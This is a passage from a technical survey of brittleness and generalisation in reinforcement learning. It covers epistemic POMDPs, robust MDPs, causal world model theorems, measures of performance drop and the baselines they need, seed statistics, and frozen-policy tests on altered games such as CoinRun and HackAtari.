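Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty with an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the environment. The agent starts with a belief P(M | D), the probability of each possible MDP M given its training data D. Each episode draws one M from this belief and keeps it fixed. The agent sees the ordinary state s but not M, and its score is

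J(π) = E over M from P(M | D) of [ value of π in M ]

If the agent's prior beliefs are sound, this average equals its expected return in the test environment. The problem arises even if the test environments resemble the training ones and the agent can fully observe every state, because limited data leave it unsure what those states imply.

In Ghosh and colleagues' repeated-guessing example, an agent looks at a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its type, out of ten. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. A correct guess ends the episode. On the training pictures, the optimal policy names the right type at once, so learning it doesn't teach the agent what to do after a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly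 at once or repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended. Two other agents performed as well as DQN in training but much better on new pictures. One ruled out each wrong answer after trying it, and the other guessed at random after its first mistake.

Suppose 90% of first guesses are right. The stubborn agent loses 20 points in each of the other 10% of episodes, an average of 2 points per episode overall. An agent that eliminates failed answers makes an average of 5 wrong guesses in those episodes, even if it chooses at random among the remaining nine answers, so its overall average loss is 0.5 points. Both agents have the same classifier and differ only in what they do after a wrong guess.

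An agent with no memory can't rule out answers, but it can hedge by guessing at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that answer. If it is 90% sure of "shirt" and 10% sure of "coat", it should guess "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%. Randomising every choice can do much worse. In a maze with ten forks, where the exit is either always left or always right, the best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and keeps to it, which succeeds in half of all attempts. Choosing at random at every fork succeeds once in 1,024 attempts.

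Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP to approximate the epistemic POMDP. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. It acts decisively only where the four agree, and otherwise varies its actions. The researchers tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark whose games generate new levels automatically. They trained it on 200 levels and tested it on the full range. LEEP clearly beat PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, on three games and matched its average score on the fourth, BigFish.

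*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExpGen, which trains several reward-seeking policies and one exploratory policy. When too few of the reward-seeking policies choose the same action, ExpGen explores for a few steps. The paper gives scores for ten games, averaged over eight runs.

| Game (test levels) | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
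| Maze | 5.78 | 6.78 | 8.33 |
| Heist | 2.54 | 4.42 | 6.91 |
| Dodgeball | 3.71 | 4.58 | 3.84 |
| BigFish | 3.82 | 5.50 | 5.99 |
| Miner | 8.76 | 0.80 | 9.48 |

PPO scored 9.45 out of 10 on its training mazes, but on new ones it barely exceeded 5, the benchmark's figure for trivial performance. LEEP beat PPO on five of the ten games. On the other five, including Miner, it trailed PPO and its training scores were also far lower, so it had failed to learn those games even in training.

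The Maze results best fit the argument about hedging. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced ExpGen's exploration with random actions, its score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, slightly below LEEP's 6.6 in the same comparison. The agent needed useful actions to take when its policy was unreliable, as well as a way to detect that unreliability.

### Planning for the worst case

Averaging over possible environments requires a probability for each one. If nobody can supply these, a designer can list the environments that seem possible and prepare for the worst of them. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, worked out this approach for MDPs in 2005. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function P with a set U of them, and its solution is the policy with the best worst case:

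max over π of [ min over P in U of V^π in environment P ]

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats robust planning as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the environment from a set the designer specifies. The performance guarantee covers only that set, so the policy may do badly in any environment the designer left out.

For a general set U, the problem is strongly NP-hard, as *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Researchers usually assume that the set is rectangular, which means that the opponent can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately. Bellman's equation then needs only one extra minimum:

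V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

This convenience makes the agent more pessimistic. Each of the bridge's ten planks holds with probability 0.995, but suppose that one may have rotted to 0.95 and nobody knows which. In the worst case, the bridge then holds with probability 0.995⁹ × 0.95, or about 0.91, so the traveller should choose it over the road, which is worth 0.8. A rectangular set can't include the constraint that at most one plank has rotted, so its worst case is that all ten have. The bridge then holds with probability 0.60, and the traveller takes the road.

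In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other does so with probability 1 − p. If p is unknown, choosing between the actions at random reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. But an opponent who can set each action's probability separately can make both lead to the bad state every time. A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the opponent choose separately for each state but can keep the link between actions. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the best policy may then have to choose at random.

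Some uncertainty sets are not fully rectangular but still give solvable problems. One type, called r-rectangular, ties transitions in different states to a few shared factors, and its designers meant it to be less pessimistic. But *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that these problems can be solved by dropping the links between states and solving the rectangular version, so the links may reduce pessimism less than intended.

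The width of the set matters as much as its shape. In the table, the bridge has a 0.95 chance of holding under the model, and the road is worth 0.8 for certain.

| Range allowed for the bridge | Worst case | Choice | Earns if bridge is sound (0.95) | Earns if bridge is rotten (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 only | 0.95 | Bridge | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 0.85 | Bridge | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 | Road | 0.80 | 0.80 |

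Using the widest set loses 0.15 when the bridge is sound, and it improves the average result only if the bridge is rotten on more than 43% of trips. An even wider set that allows both routes to fail completely gives the agent no reason to prefer either, because both then have a worst case of 0.

A worst-case planner also ignores how unlikely the worst case is. If an action earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 10 otherwise, it is worth 0.89 on average, but a planner whose uncertainty set contains the losing environment will always refuse it. The planner will not test the action to learn which environment it is in, either. A rectangular robust MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the agent gains nothing in its own calculation from remembering earlier outcomes. In the epistemic POMDP, by contrast, much of the benefit comes from learning during the episode.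 Building risk aversion into a planner's search involves the same trade-off between caution and average reward.

### Robust agents and causal models

An agent must get its list of possible environments, or its belief over them, from some source. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a wide enough family of shifts must have learned a causal model, whatever its training method. Such a model describes what would follow if someone changed part of the environment.

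Data from an unchanged environment may not show which causal explanation is correct. Suppose a traveller notices that a flag flies over a bridge on days when the bridge is weak. A warden may be raising the flag as a warning, or the heavy flagpole may be straining the bridge. As long as nobody interferes, both explanations predict the same records and support the same policy of crossing only when no flag is flying. If someone takes the flagpole away, then on a day when the flag would have flown, the traveller should stay off the bridge if the flag was a warning, but can cross if the flagpole was causing the weakness.

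The theorem treats a shift as a local intervention, which changes one variable by a rule that takes no account of the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. It rests on these assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under every such intervention and every random mixture of them.
- The agent receives a description of the shift before it chooses a policy.
- The agent's decision does not affect its reward by way of the environment. This excludes ordinary MDPs, where actions change the state.
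- At least one change in the environment's probabilities changes the best policy.

For almost all environments of this kind, an observer who knows the reward function can use the agent's choices alone to work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the reward. The exceptions are environments with finely tuned probabilities.

The proof works by inferring an agent's beliefs from the point at which its decision changes. Suppose an observer wants to find out how reliable a traveller thinks the bridge is. The observer announces that someone will close the bridge with probability q and that nothing else has changed. If the traveller believes the bridge holds with probability b, crossing it is now worth (1 − q)b, and an optimal traveller switches to the road when this falls below 0.8. A switch at q = 0.158 therefore implies that b is 0.8 / 0.842, or about 0.95. The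 full proof applies the same method to each variable in turn, working back from the reward to its causes.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to its regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links may be lost. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse: an agent with a good causal model can find a low-regret policy for any known shift of this kind. An agent that has not learned the causal model must do badly under at least one shift in the family. The theorem doesn't identify that shift or show that it is likely to occur, so an agent with a poor causal model could still do well under the few shifts it meets.

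The essay *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* raises two objections to the theorem. Real agents have to detect a shift through their senses, whereas agents in the theorem are given a description of it. The theorem also concerns only behaviour, so it does not show that the agent stores or consults anything like a model internally. An observer can reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, much as economists can infer preferences from consistent betting.

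Richens and Everitt correctly answer the objection about senses by noting that an agent that does well without a description of the shift would do equally well if it received one and ignored it, so the theorem still applies. But an agent that can't sense a shift may be unable to keep its regret low, and then the theorem does not apply. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) handles unannounced shifts by having the agent maintain a joint belief about the current state and which shift has occurred. The objection about internal structure stands, but it matters little for brittleness because brittleness concerns behaviour.

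The most restrictive assumption for planning is that the agent's decision does not affect its environment. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) gives the example of a sprinkler controller whose reward depends on how damp the lawn is. Watering changes the lawn, so the original theorem does not cover even this simple task. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which actions affect the environment, and shows how to apply it to POMDPs. Ceriscioli notes that how different training methods affect what an agent learns about causes is still an open question.

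A related theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in an environment that does not change. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can carry out any sequence of up to n subgoals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

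√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To estimate the probability that an action will succeed, the observer makes the agent bet on whether it will succeed more than k times in n attempts, and records the value of k at which the agent switches its bet. For P = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most 0.10 when n = 11 and 0.03 when n = 101. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any model.

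The bound is much weaker for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimated probability of a transition that happens 1% of the time may be off by 1.5 percentage points, so the agent's choices need not reflect that transition at all. Yet in the long tasks considered in the simulation lemma, misplacing 1% of the probability at every step could reduce the value achieved by half the maximum.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches similar conclusions from weaker premises. The agent's regret has to be low only on average over a set of prediction tasks, its policy may be stochastic, and it may see only part of the state. In that last case, it also needs a memory that separates histories with different likely futures. The results still depend on which tasks the agent faces, because, as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations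 its goals never test. For example, a traveller who has only had to cross on dry days can choose perfectly every time without knowing how rain affects the bridge.

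## Measures of brittleness and the baselines they need

Researchers test whether a policy is brittle by comparing its scores before and after a shift. Different ways of making this comparison can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. The main difficulty is telling whether a score fell because the agent responded badly or because the environment became harder.

### Splitting the drop

When the bridge rotted, the traveller's drop of 0.35 consisted of an unavoidable 0.15 and a regret of 0.20. The same split works for any policy π that was optimal before the shift:

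V^π_old − V^π_new = (V⋆_old − V⋆_new) + (V⋆_new − V^π_new)

The first bracket is the fall in the best achievable value, and the second is the regret. The equation holds because V^π_old equals V⋆_old for an optimal policy, and the two V⋆_new terms cancel.

Few trained policies are optimal even in the world they trained in. For these, the drop equals the fall in the best achievable value plus the change in regret:

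V^π_old − V^π_new = (V⋆_old − V⋆_new) + (regret_new − regret_old)

A policy can have large regret after a shift even if the shift caused none of it, because the policy may have been just as far from the best one before the shift.

### Two agents and several verdicts

Suppose a shift raises a random policy's score from 10 to 30 and lowers the best possible score from 120 to 70. Agent A's score falls from 100 to 60, and agent B's falls from 50 to 45.

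| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw drop | old − new | 40 | 5 |
| Relative drop | (old − new) / old | 40% | 10% |
| Regret after the shift | best − score | 10 | 25 |
| Normalised score before | (score − random) / (best − random) | 82% | 36% |
| Normalised score after | same, with the new random and best scores | 75% | 37.5% |

After the shift, A still scores 15 points higher than B and is much closer to the best possible score, even though A looks far more brittle by either measure of the drop. B's drop was small because its score was already low before the shift. A perfect policy would have fallen from 120 to 70, a relative drop of 42%, which is slightly more than A's.

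Regret also has a weakness here. It fell from 20 to 10 for A and from 70 to 25 for B, partly because the gap between random and perfect play shrank from 110 points to 40. As a share of that gap, A's regret rose from 18% to 25%, while B's hardly changed. The shift therefore harmed A slightly, and B performed poorly both before and after it. Someone choosing an agent for the changed environment should compare the scores there, which favor A.

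*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases like this from the published results of a benchmark of agents that act on camera images. In a driving simulator, a method called DrQ scored about 38 in training and 23 in the hardest weather, a loss of 40%. Another method, SRM, fell from about 92 to 45, a loss of 51%, but still scored nearly twice as much as DrQ. The percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published graphs.

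A relative drop also depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the designer adds 100 points to every score, A goes from 200 to 160 and its drop becomes 20%, although its behaviour has not changed. When scores can be negative, the percentage may stop making sense. On unfamiliar road layouts, a third driving method fell from about 87 to −2.5, a loss of 103%.

Normalising between a random and a best score removes this dependence on zero, but the result depends on which world the two reference scores come from. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, keeps the references for each task fixed under every shift. With the old references of 10 and 120, A gets 45% after the shift and B gets 32%, while a perfect policy would get only 55%. Fixed references allow a fair comparison of agents under the same shift, but the fall in an agent's normalised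 score still combines the added difficulty of the task with the agent's failure to respond to the shift.

The upper reference can also mean different things in different tasks. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, it is an expert's score for some simulated robots, the highest possible reward for a reaching task, and one learning algorithm's score for a lunar lander. A score of 100 is therefore perfect on the reaching task but may leave room for improvement on the lander.

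### Regret, and a measure that borrows its name

In NS-Gym, the toolkit of changing environments, Keplinger and colleagues define regret for a change from an old MDP, M₀, to a new one, M₁. It is the return in M₁ of the policy that is optimal there, minus the return in M₁ of the policy that was optimal in M₀:

Regret = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, π₁⋆(sₜ)) ] − E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, π₀⋆(sₜ)) ]

Each policy visits its own states, but both act in the new world. The formula needs π₁⋆, which is usually unknown, so the toolkit also offers a substitute called "ensemble regret". To compute it, a researcher takes a set of policies that perform stably in the old world, runs them in both worlds, and averages the difference:

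Ensemble regret = average over policies and episodes of (return in M₁ − return in M₀)

Ensemble regret is a performance drop with its sign reversed, so a loss is negative. For A and B it is (−40 − 5) / 2 = −22.5, while their average regret after the shift is 17.5. It can also show a loss where there is no regret. When the flood damaged both of the traveller's routes, the bridge was still the best plan, but its ensemble regret would be −0.35. When the road improved and the traveller kept taking the bridge, the ensemble regret would be 0, although the traveller was giving up 0.05 on every trip.

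Keplinger and colleagues offer the measure for assessing how difficult a changing environment is, and it is reasonable for this if the chosen policies are typical. It cannot show whether a particular agent responded badly, because it never compares two policies in the same world.

### How large was the shift?

Calling a policy brittle also requires a measure of the shift, since a large loss after a huge change is no surprise. For random environments, NS-Gym provides the "PAMCTS-Bound", the largest change in the probability of any single next state:

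max over s, a and s′ of | P₀(s′ | s, a) − P₁(s′ | s, a) |

In one of the toolkit's tasks, an agent crosses a frozen lake. It moves in its intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. If the ice becomes slipperier and these probabilities change to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the bound is 0.3. That is also the share of probability that has moved, which is the quantity in the simulation lemma.

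The two can be very different when an action has many possible outcomes. Suppose an action used to lead to one of 100 states with equal probability and now leads to one of 100 entirely different states. All of the probability has moved, but no state's probability has changed by more than 0.01, so the bound is 0.01. The bound can also be too large, because one large change in a state that no sensible policy visits is enough to raise it. It also ignores changes in reward.

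The name comes from PA-MCTS, a planner that mixes action values learned before the change, with weight α, and values from a new search, with weight 1 − α. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) proves that this planner's return falls short of the best by at most

2(αε + (1 − α)δ) / (1 − γ)

Here ε bounds how far the old action values are from the correct new ones, and δ bounds the error of the search. With α = 1, the planner relies only on its old values, and ε measures the shift in units of value. Unlike the change in probabilities, ε is zero if the shift leaves every action's value unchanged. But computing ε requires the new optimal values, so a researcher has to solve the changed task first.

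Experimenters more often describe a shift in physical units. Chen and colleagues arranged their shifts in four levels. For a simulated one-legged hopper, level one changes gravity by 10% and level four by 40%. For a reaching arm, level one cuts motor strength by 60% and level four doubles motor strength. The levels rank the shifts to one quantity, but the size of a level-one shift differs between tasks.

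Even a careful measurement of how much the input changed may not predict how much performance will drop. Chen and colleagues tested a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images in a simulator. Their strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the same images seven times as much and barely reduced performance. The blur presumably removed edges that the model needed to place its grippers, while the brightness change left those edges visible.

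### Scores over a range of shifts

A test at a single size of shift can miss the point at which a policy fails. With several sizes, a researcher can plot the score against the size d and take the average height of the curve, which is the area under it divided by its width:

Average score = (1 / d_max) ∫ score(d) dd, from 0 to d_max

Suppose one policy scores 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 at shift sizes 0 to 4, and another scores 100, 100, 90, 0 and 0. With straight lines between the points, both average 60. If the policies will only meet shifts up to size 2, the averages are 80 and 97.5, so the second policy is better. At size 3 the second policy scores 0 while the first still scores 40, which matters if shifts that large are likely. The average also depends on the scale used to measure shifts, and would change if, for example, gravity were measured on a logarithmic scale. It is therefore a fair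 summary only if the spacing of the sizes reflects how often they occur.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, robust methods scored 10.3 points more than standard ones at the lowest level of shift but only 5.1 points more at the highest. An average over all levels would not show that this advantage roughly halves. Similar scores at every level of shift can also mean that a method fails at all of them. Wibowo and colleagues point to a method for controlling a simulated robot hand that succeeded about 90% of the time in training but never under either easy or hard changes of colour.

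*Tracking Drift* (2026) uses a different area under a curve. It plots return against training time and compares the area when the environment changes with the area when it stays the same. This comparison covers both the fall in return and the recovery, but it doesn't show how performance depends on the size of the change.

A designer who cares most about failures can use the worst score over the tested shifts (min over d of V^π_d) or a tail average, such as the mean of the worst 5% of episodes. If a policy scores 100 in 95 episodes and 0 in five, its mean is 95 but its 5% tail average is 0. A policy that always scores 94 has a slightly lower mean, but its tail average is also 94.

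The worst score may come from a world in which every policy does badly, so the largest regret is often more informative. Choosing a policy by its worst score can also mean accepting much lower scores in other conditions. In the driving tests, which covered three kinds of weather and a set of new road layouts, SRM scored 90, 63, 45 and 13, and DrQ scored 32, 22, 23 and 16. DrQ's worst score is three points higher than SRM's, but its average is 23, compared with 53 for SRM.

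Noise biases the worst of several scores downward, just as it biases the best upward. If ten shifts are equally harmful and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest of the ten will be about 7.7 points too low on average. An agent tested on more shifts will therefore look more brittle than an equally robust agent tested on fewer.

### Time to recover

For agents that keep learning, *Tracking Drift* measures the number of steps from an abrupt change until performance first returns to its earlier level. This works if the best achievable value hasn't changed. Agent A would have to return to 100 when the maximum is now 70, so by this definition it would never recover, however well it adapted. A target such as 90% of a retrained policy's score would avoid this problem.

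Wibowo and colleagues measure recovery time against the same target for all agents, and they count a run that never reaches it as taking the whole observation period. They tested three learning algorithms on a 30-by-30 grid, changed one part of the environment after episode 250, and observed another 150 episodes, with five runs each. When the obstacles began to move, DQN took 91 episodes on average to recover and finished with a success rate of 0.91. PPO's average recovery time was shorter, at 84 episodes, but its final success rate was only 0.40.

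One likely reason is that a run counts as needing no recovery if it never falls below its own average from before the change. An agent that had learned little before the change can easily meet that condition, and PPO's success rate at that stage was 0.73, compared with 0.96 for DQN. Recovery times therefore need to be reported with final scores and the number of runs that never recovered.

Smoothing can distort the results too. The study also reports the immediate impact of each change, the difference between the last score before it and the first one after. Each score is a success rate over the preceding 50 episodes, so one new episode can move it by at most 0.02. When the agent's starting position changed, DQN's immediate impact was only −0.02, but that is the largest fall the calculation allows, and DQN's success rate later fell to 0.29.

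Wibowo and colleagues combine several of these quantities into a single shift adaptation score:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [ 1 + (T_rec / H)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end) ]

Z_end is the last score in the observation period, and Z_final is the average score over the period, moved part of the way towards the average before the change. T_rec is the recovery time, H is the length of the period, and Δ_rec is the rise from the lowest score to the last. Oddly, if two agents have the same recovery time, Z_end and Z_final, the one that fell further receives the smaller penalty because its rise is larger. The study recommends reporting the score with its parts, which is sensible because the parts are easier to interpret.

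### What each baseline isolates

Most of these measures need a second score from the changed world. The choice of baseline determines what the difference means.

| Baseline in the changed world | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Random policy | Whether the agent still does anything useful |
| Frozen copy of the agent | How much its adaptation has gained |
| Policy retrained there | The agent's regret |
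| Same agent, told of the change | What it loses by not knowing |
| Simple hand-written controller | Whether a learned policy is worth having |
| Human | Whether the altered task is hard for a capable player |

A random policy has to be retested after each shift because the shift can change its score too. B's score fell only from 50 to 45, but the random policy's rose from 10 to 30, so B's lead shrank from 40 points to 15.

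Retraining gives an estimate of the best achievable value that can be too low but never too high. If the true best is 70 and A scores 60, but the retrained policy reaches only 62, A's regret will appear to be 2 instead of 10. If retraining goes badly enough, the frozen policy will outperform the retrained one and the estimated regret will be negative. Researchers should therefore give the retrained policy at least as much training and tuning as the original had. In small MDPs, they can avoid the problem by solving Bellman's equation exactly.

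Testing the agent with a description of the change separates its regret into two parts. If A would score 68 with an accurate description of the new world, 8 of its 10 points of regret come from lack of information and 2 from failing to use what it knows. The split depends on how well the agent can use the description, and a planner can usually use it better than a trained network can.

Comparing agents with human players, as has been done on altered Atari games, helps show whether a shift is modest. If people adjust within a minute, the difficulty of the new task is unlikely to explain a collapse in the agent's score. But people have a lifetime of knowledge about objects and obstacles, so the comparison doesn't show that a better learning algorithm could have done as well from the agent's training data alone.

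### How many runs are enough

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies because the starting weights and the agent's exploration are random. Researchers set this randomness with a number called a seed. Testing one trained policy for a thousand episodes measures that policy precisely but shows little about what the algorithm would produce with another seed.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual 95% confidence interval for an average over n seeds:

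average ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation between seeds, and t is a factor that is larger for small n. If s is 5 points, the interval is ±12.4 points with three seeds and ±3.6 with ten. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval averaged over tasks was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three seeds were not enough to show which method was better.

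Detecting a small difference takes many more seeds. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, each of the two groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, applies this kind of calculation to its own measured deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points requires 16 seeds per group, a gain of 3 points requires 44, and a gain of 2 points requires 99.

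Comparing how far two agents' scores drop can be harder still, because each drop is the difference between two noisy scores. If an agent's scores before and after the shift were unrelated, detecting a 5-point difference between two agents' drops would take 32 seeds per agent, instead of the 16 needed to detect the same difference between single scores. But researchers can test the same trained policies before and after the shift, and policies that score well before it tend to score well after it. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.8, seven seeds per agent are enough.

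Researchers can pair different algorithms in a similar way. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used the same 50 seeds for every algorithm and averaged the 50 differences between matching runs. Pairing reduces the noise only if a seed that suits one algorithm tends to suit the other.

The formula with t works best when scores follow a bell curve, which scores in reinforcement learning often don't. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs and records how much the average varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends resampling runs separately within each task and then combining the tasks. Its intervals were too narrow with three runs but good from about ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap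 intervals in an example with a single task, where noise could not be averaged across tasks.

Both works discuss the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the ordinary mean when there are few runs, but it can discard the failures that a study of brittleness is meant to find. If six of eight policies score 90 after a shift and two score 0, the interquartile mean is 90 and the ordinary mean is 67.5. Reporting a tail average as well would reveal the two failures.

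Large benchmarks can also produce many false positives. Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms under 110 altered conditions each, for a total of 2,200 combinations. If a researcher tested each combination separately at the 5% level and no algorithm had any real effect, about 110 results would still look significant by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends corrections for this, such as requiring much stronger evidence from each test when there are many.

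### Performance over time

An agent's average score over all episodes after a shift can hide a steady decline. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) imagine three agents in an environment that keeps getting worse. All three average 10 points, but one holds steady, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and ends lowest.

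When the experimenter controls the shift, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend running a second copy of the agent in an unchanged world and computing a difference in differences:

impact = (shifted copy: after − before) − (unshifted copy: after − before)

The second copy matters most for agents that are still learning. In Wibowo and colleagues' grid tests, PPO's average success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.81 after a change that made its choice of actions less precise. PPO did even better in the runs without the change, so the change had slowed its progress, although comparing only before and after would suggest that it helped.

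Fujimoto and colleagues justify the method for deterministic environments with fixed seeds, where the two copies behave identically until the shift. In a random environment, the copies can also behave differently by chance, so the experimenter has to average over many pairs.

When shifts arrive at unknown times, Fujimoto and colleagues instead fit a trend to each agent's recent scores and extend it by 100 episodes. The trend flattens over time, and a 99% prediction interval around it shows where future scores are likely to fall. They count one agent as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the intervals do not overlap. This method can project a decline that has already begun, but it can't predict a new kind of shift.

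The two methods gave different impressions of the same agents. Fujimoto and colleagues tested PPO and another standard algorithm, A2C, on Atari games while adding small, deliberately misleading changes to the images. Under constant interference, PPO generally lost at least as much as A2C, so A2C looked more robust. Under occasional interference, PPO's forecasts were higher, although the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. PPO had also started with higher scores, so it could lose more and still finish ahead, as A did against B.

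They also used the first method on a group of five agents that jointly manage a simulated power system. Swapping one or two members for agents trained in another group did little harm, while swapping three cut performance sharply. Swapping in a single untrained agent lowered performance more than swapping in three trained ones. The number of agents replaced was therefore a poor measure of the size of the shift.

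### How many versions of the task

Even with enough seeds, a result may hold only for the version of the task tested. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for traffic lights. Published comparisons often use a few intersections, but a city has hundreds, with different layouts and amounts of traffic. The researchers simulated 164 intersections from Salt Lake City and compared four learning methods with two conventional controllers, one that runs a tuned fixed schedule and one, called max pressure, that responds to the traffic.

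They scored each controller by the average delay per vehicle, relative to an untuned fixed schedule, so lower is better. Common types of intersection counted for more:

overall score = Σ (score on intersection i × importance of intersection i)

On the single intersection in the earlier comparison, the learning method IPPO did well, scoring 0.84. Over all 164, it scored 1.7, the worst of the six and worse than the untuned schedule. Both conventional controllers beat all four learning methods. Without those two simple baselines, the study would have shown only how the learning methods compared with each other.

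Standard test problems gave similar results. Four methods had perfect scores on the usual version of Cart Pole, but their scores differed when Jayawardana and colleagues varied the task in 576 ways. In an obstacle course for a simulated quadcopter, two methods did equally well on one layout, but their scores differed by about 0.75 on another, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal.

The researchers trained each method from scratch on every version, so these results show that the ranking of learning methods is unstable, not that frozen policies are brittle. A test of frozen policies has the same sampling problem, because its altered worlds are also a small sample of the many possible ones.

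Testing every version takes a lot of computation when each needs its own training run. Jayawardana and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar intersections and training on one representative from each group, weighted by its group's importance. This generally gave better estimates than picking intersections at random, but getting reasonably close to the true score still took about half of the full set.

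## Fixed policies tested in altered games and simulations

A direct way to test for brittleness is to train a policy in one environment, freeze it, change one thing in that environment and compare its scores before and after. Because the frozen policy can't learn, the test measures robustness rather than adaptation. Games and simulators suit this test because an experimenter can change gravity, a colour or an opponent's habits and keep everything else the same, which is seldom possible with a real machine.

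### New physics and new levels

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the design to six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a one-legged robot hop. Each task had three versions. The default version fixed the physical parameters, the random version drew them from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version drew them from just outside that range. For example, a pendulum's length was 1 in the default version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

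Packer and colleagues counted how often an agent reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO succeeded in 78% of episodes when it trained and tested on the default version, and in 71% when it trained and tested on the random version, which they call interpolation. Its success rate for extrapolation, which combines three tests on physics outside the training range, was 48%. Results varied greatly by task. On the hopping robot, PPO's success rate was 86% on the default version, 40% for interpolation and 10% for extrapolation, while A2C succeeded in 94% of episodes on the extrapolation tests of Cart Pole.

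Most of the methods designed for generalisation did worse than plain training on varied physics. The exception was EPOpt, which trains on the worst tenth of episodes. It reached 85% on interpolation and 59% on extrapolation with PPO, but failed to learn even the default tasks with A2C.

The size of these drops depends partly on the ranges, which Packer and colleagues chose by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Some of the altered tasks, such as balancing a long, light pole, are also harder for any policy. The extrapolation figure does not separate this added difficulty from a policy's poor response to the change.

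CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so researchers can vary how many an agent trains on. Cobbe and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and that the gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew.

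*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 study by di Langosco and colleagues in which CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The coin was always at the end during training, so both habits earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran and jumped well, but they ran past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Training on more levels with the coin at the end would not have corrected the error, because those levels would contain no evidence against the wrong goal.

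### Easier games, lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses easier versions of games to rule out added difficulty as the cause of a drop in performance. If the best achievable value stays the same or goes up, the whole drop must come from added regret.

Because the source code of Atari games is not public, the tool HackAtari alters the games by overwriting values in memory while they run. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Some variations change colours, and others change how objects behave.

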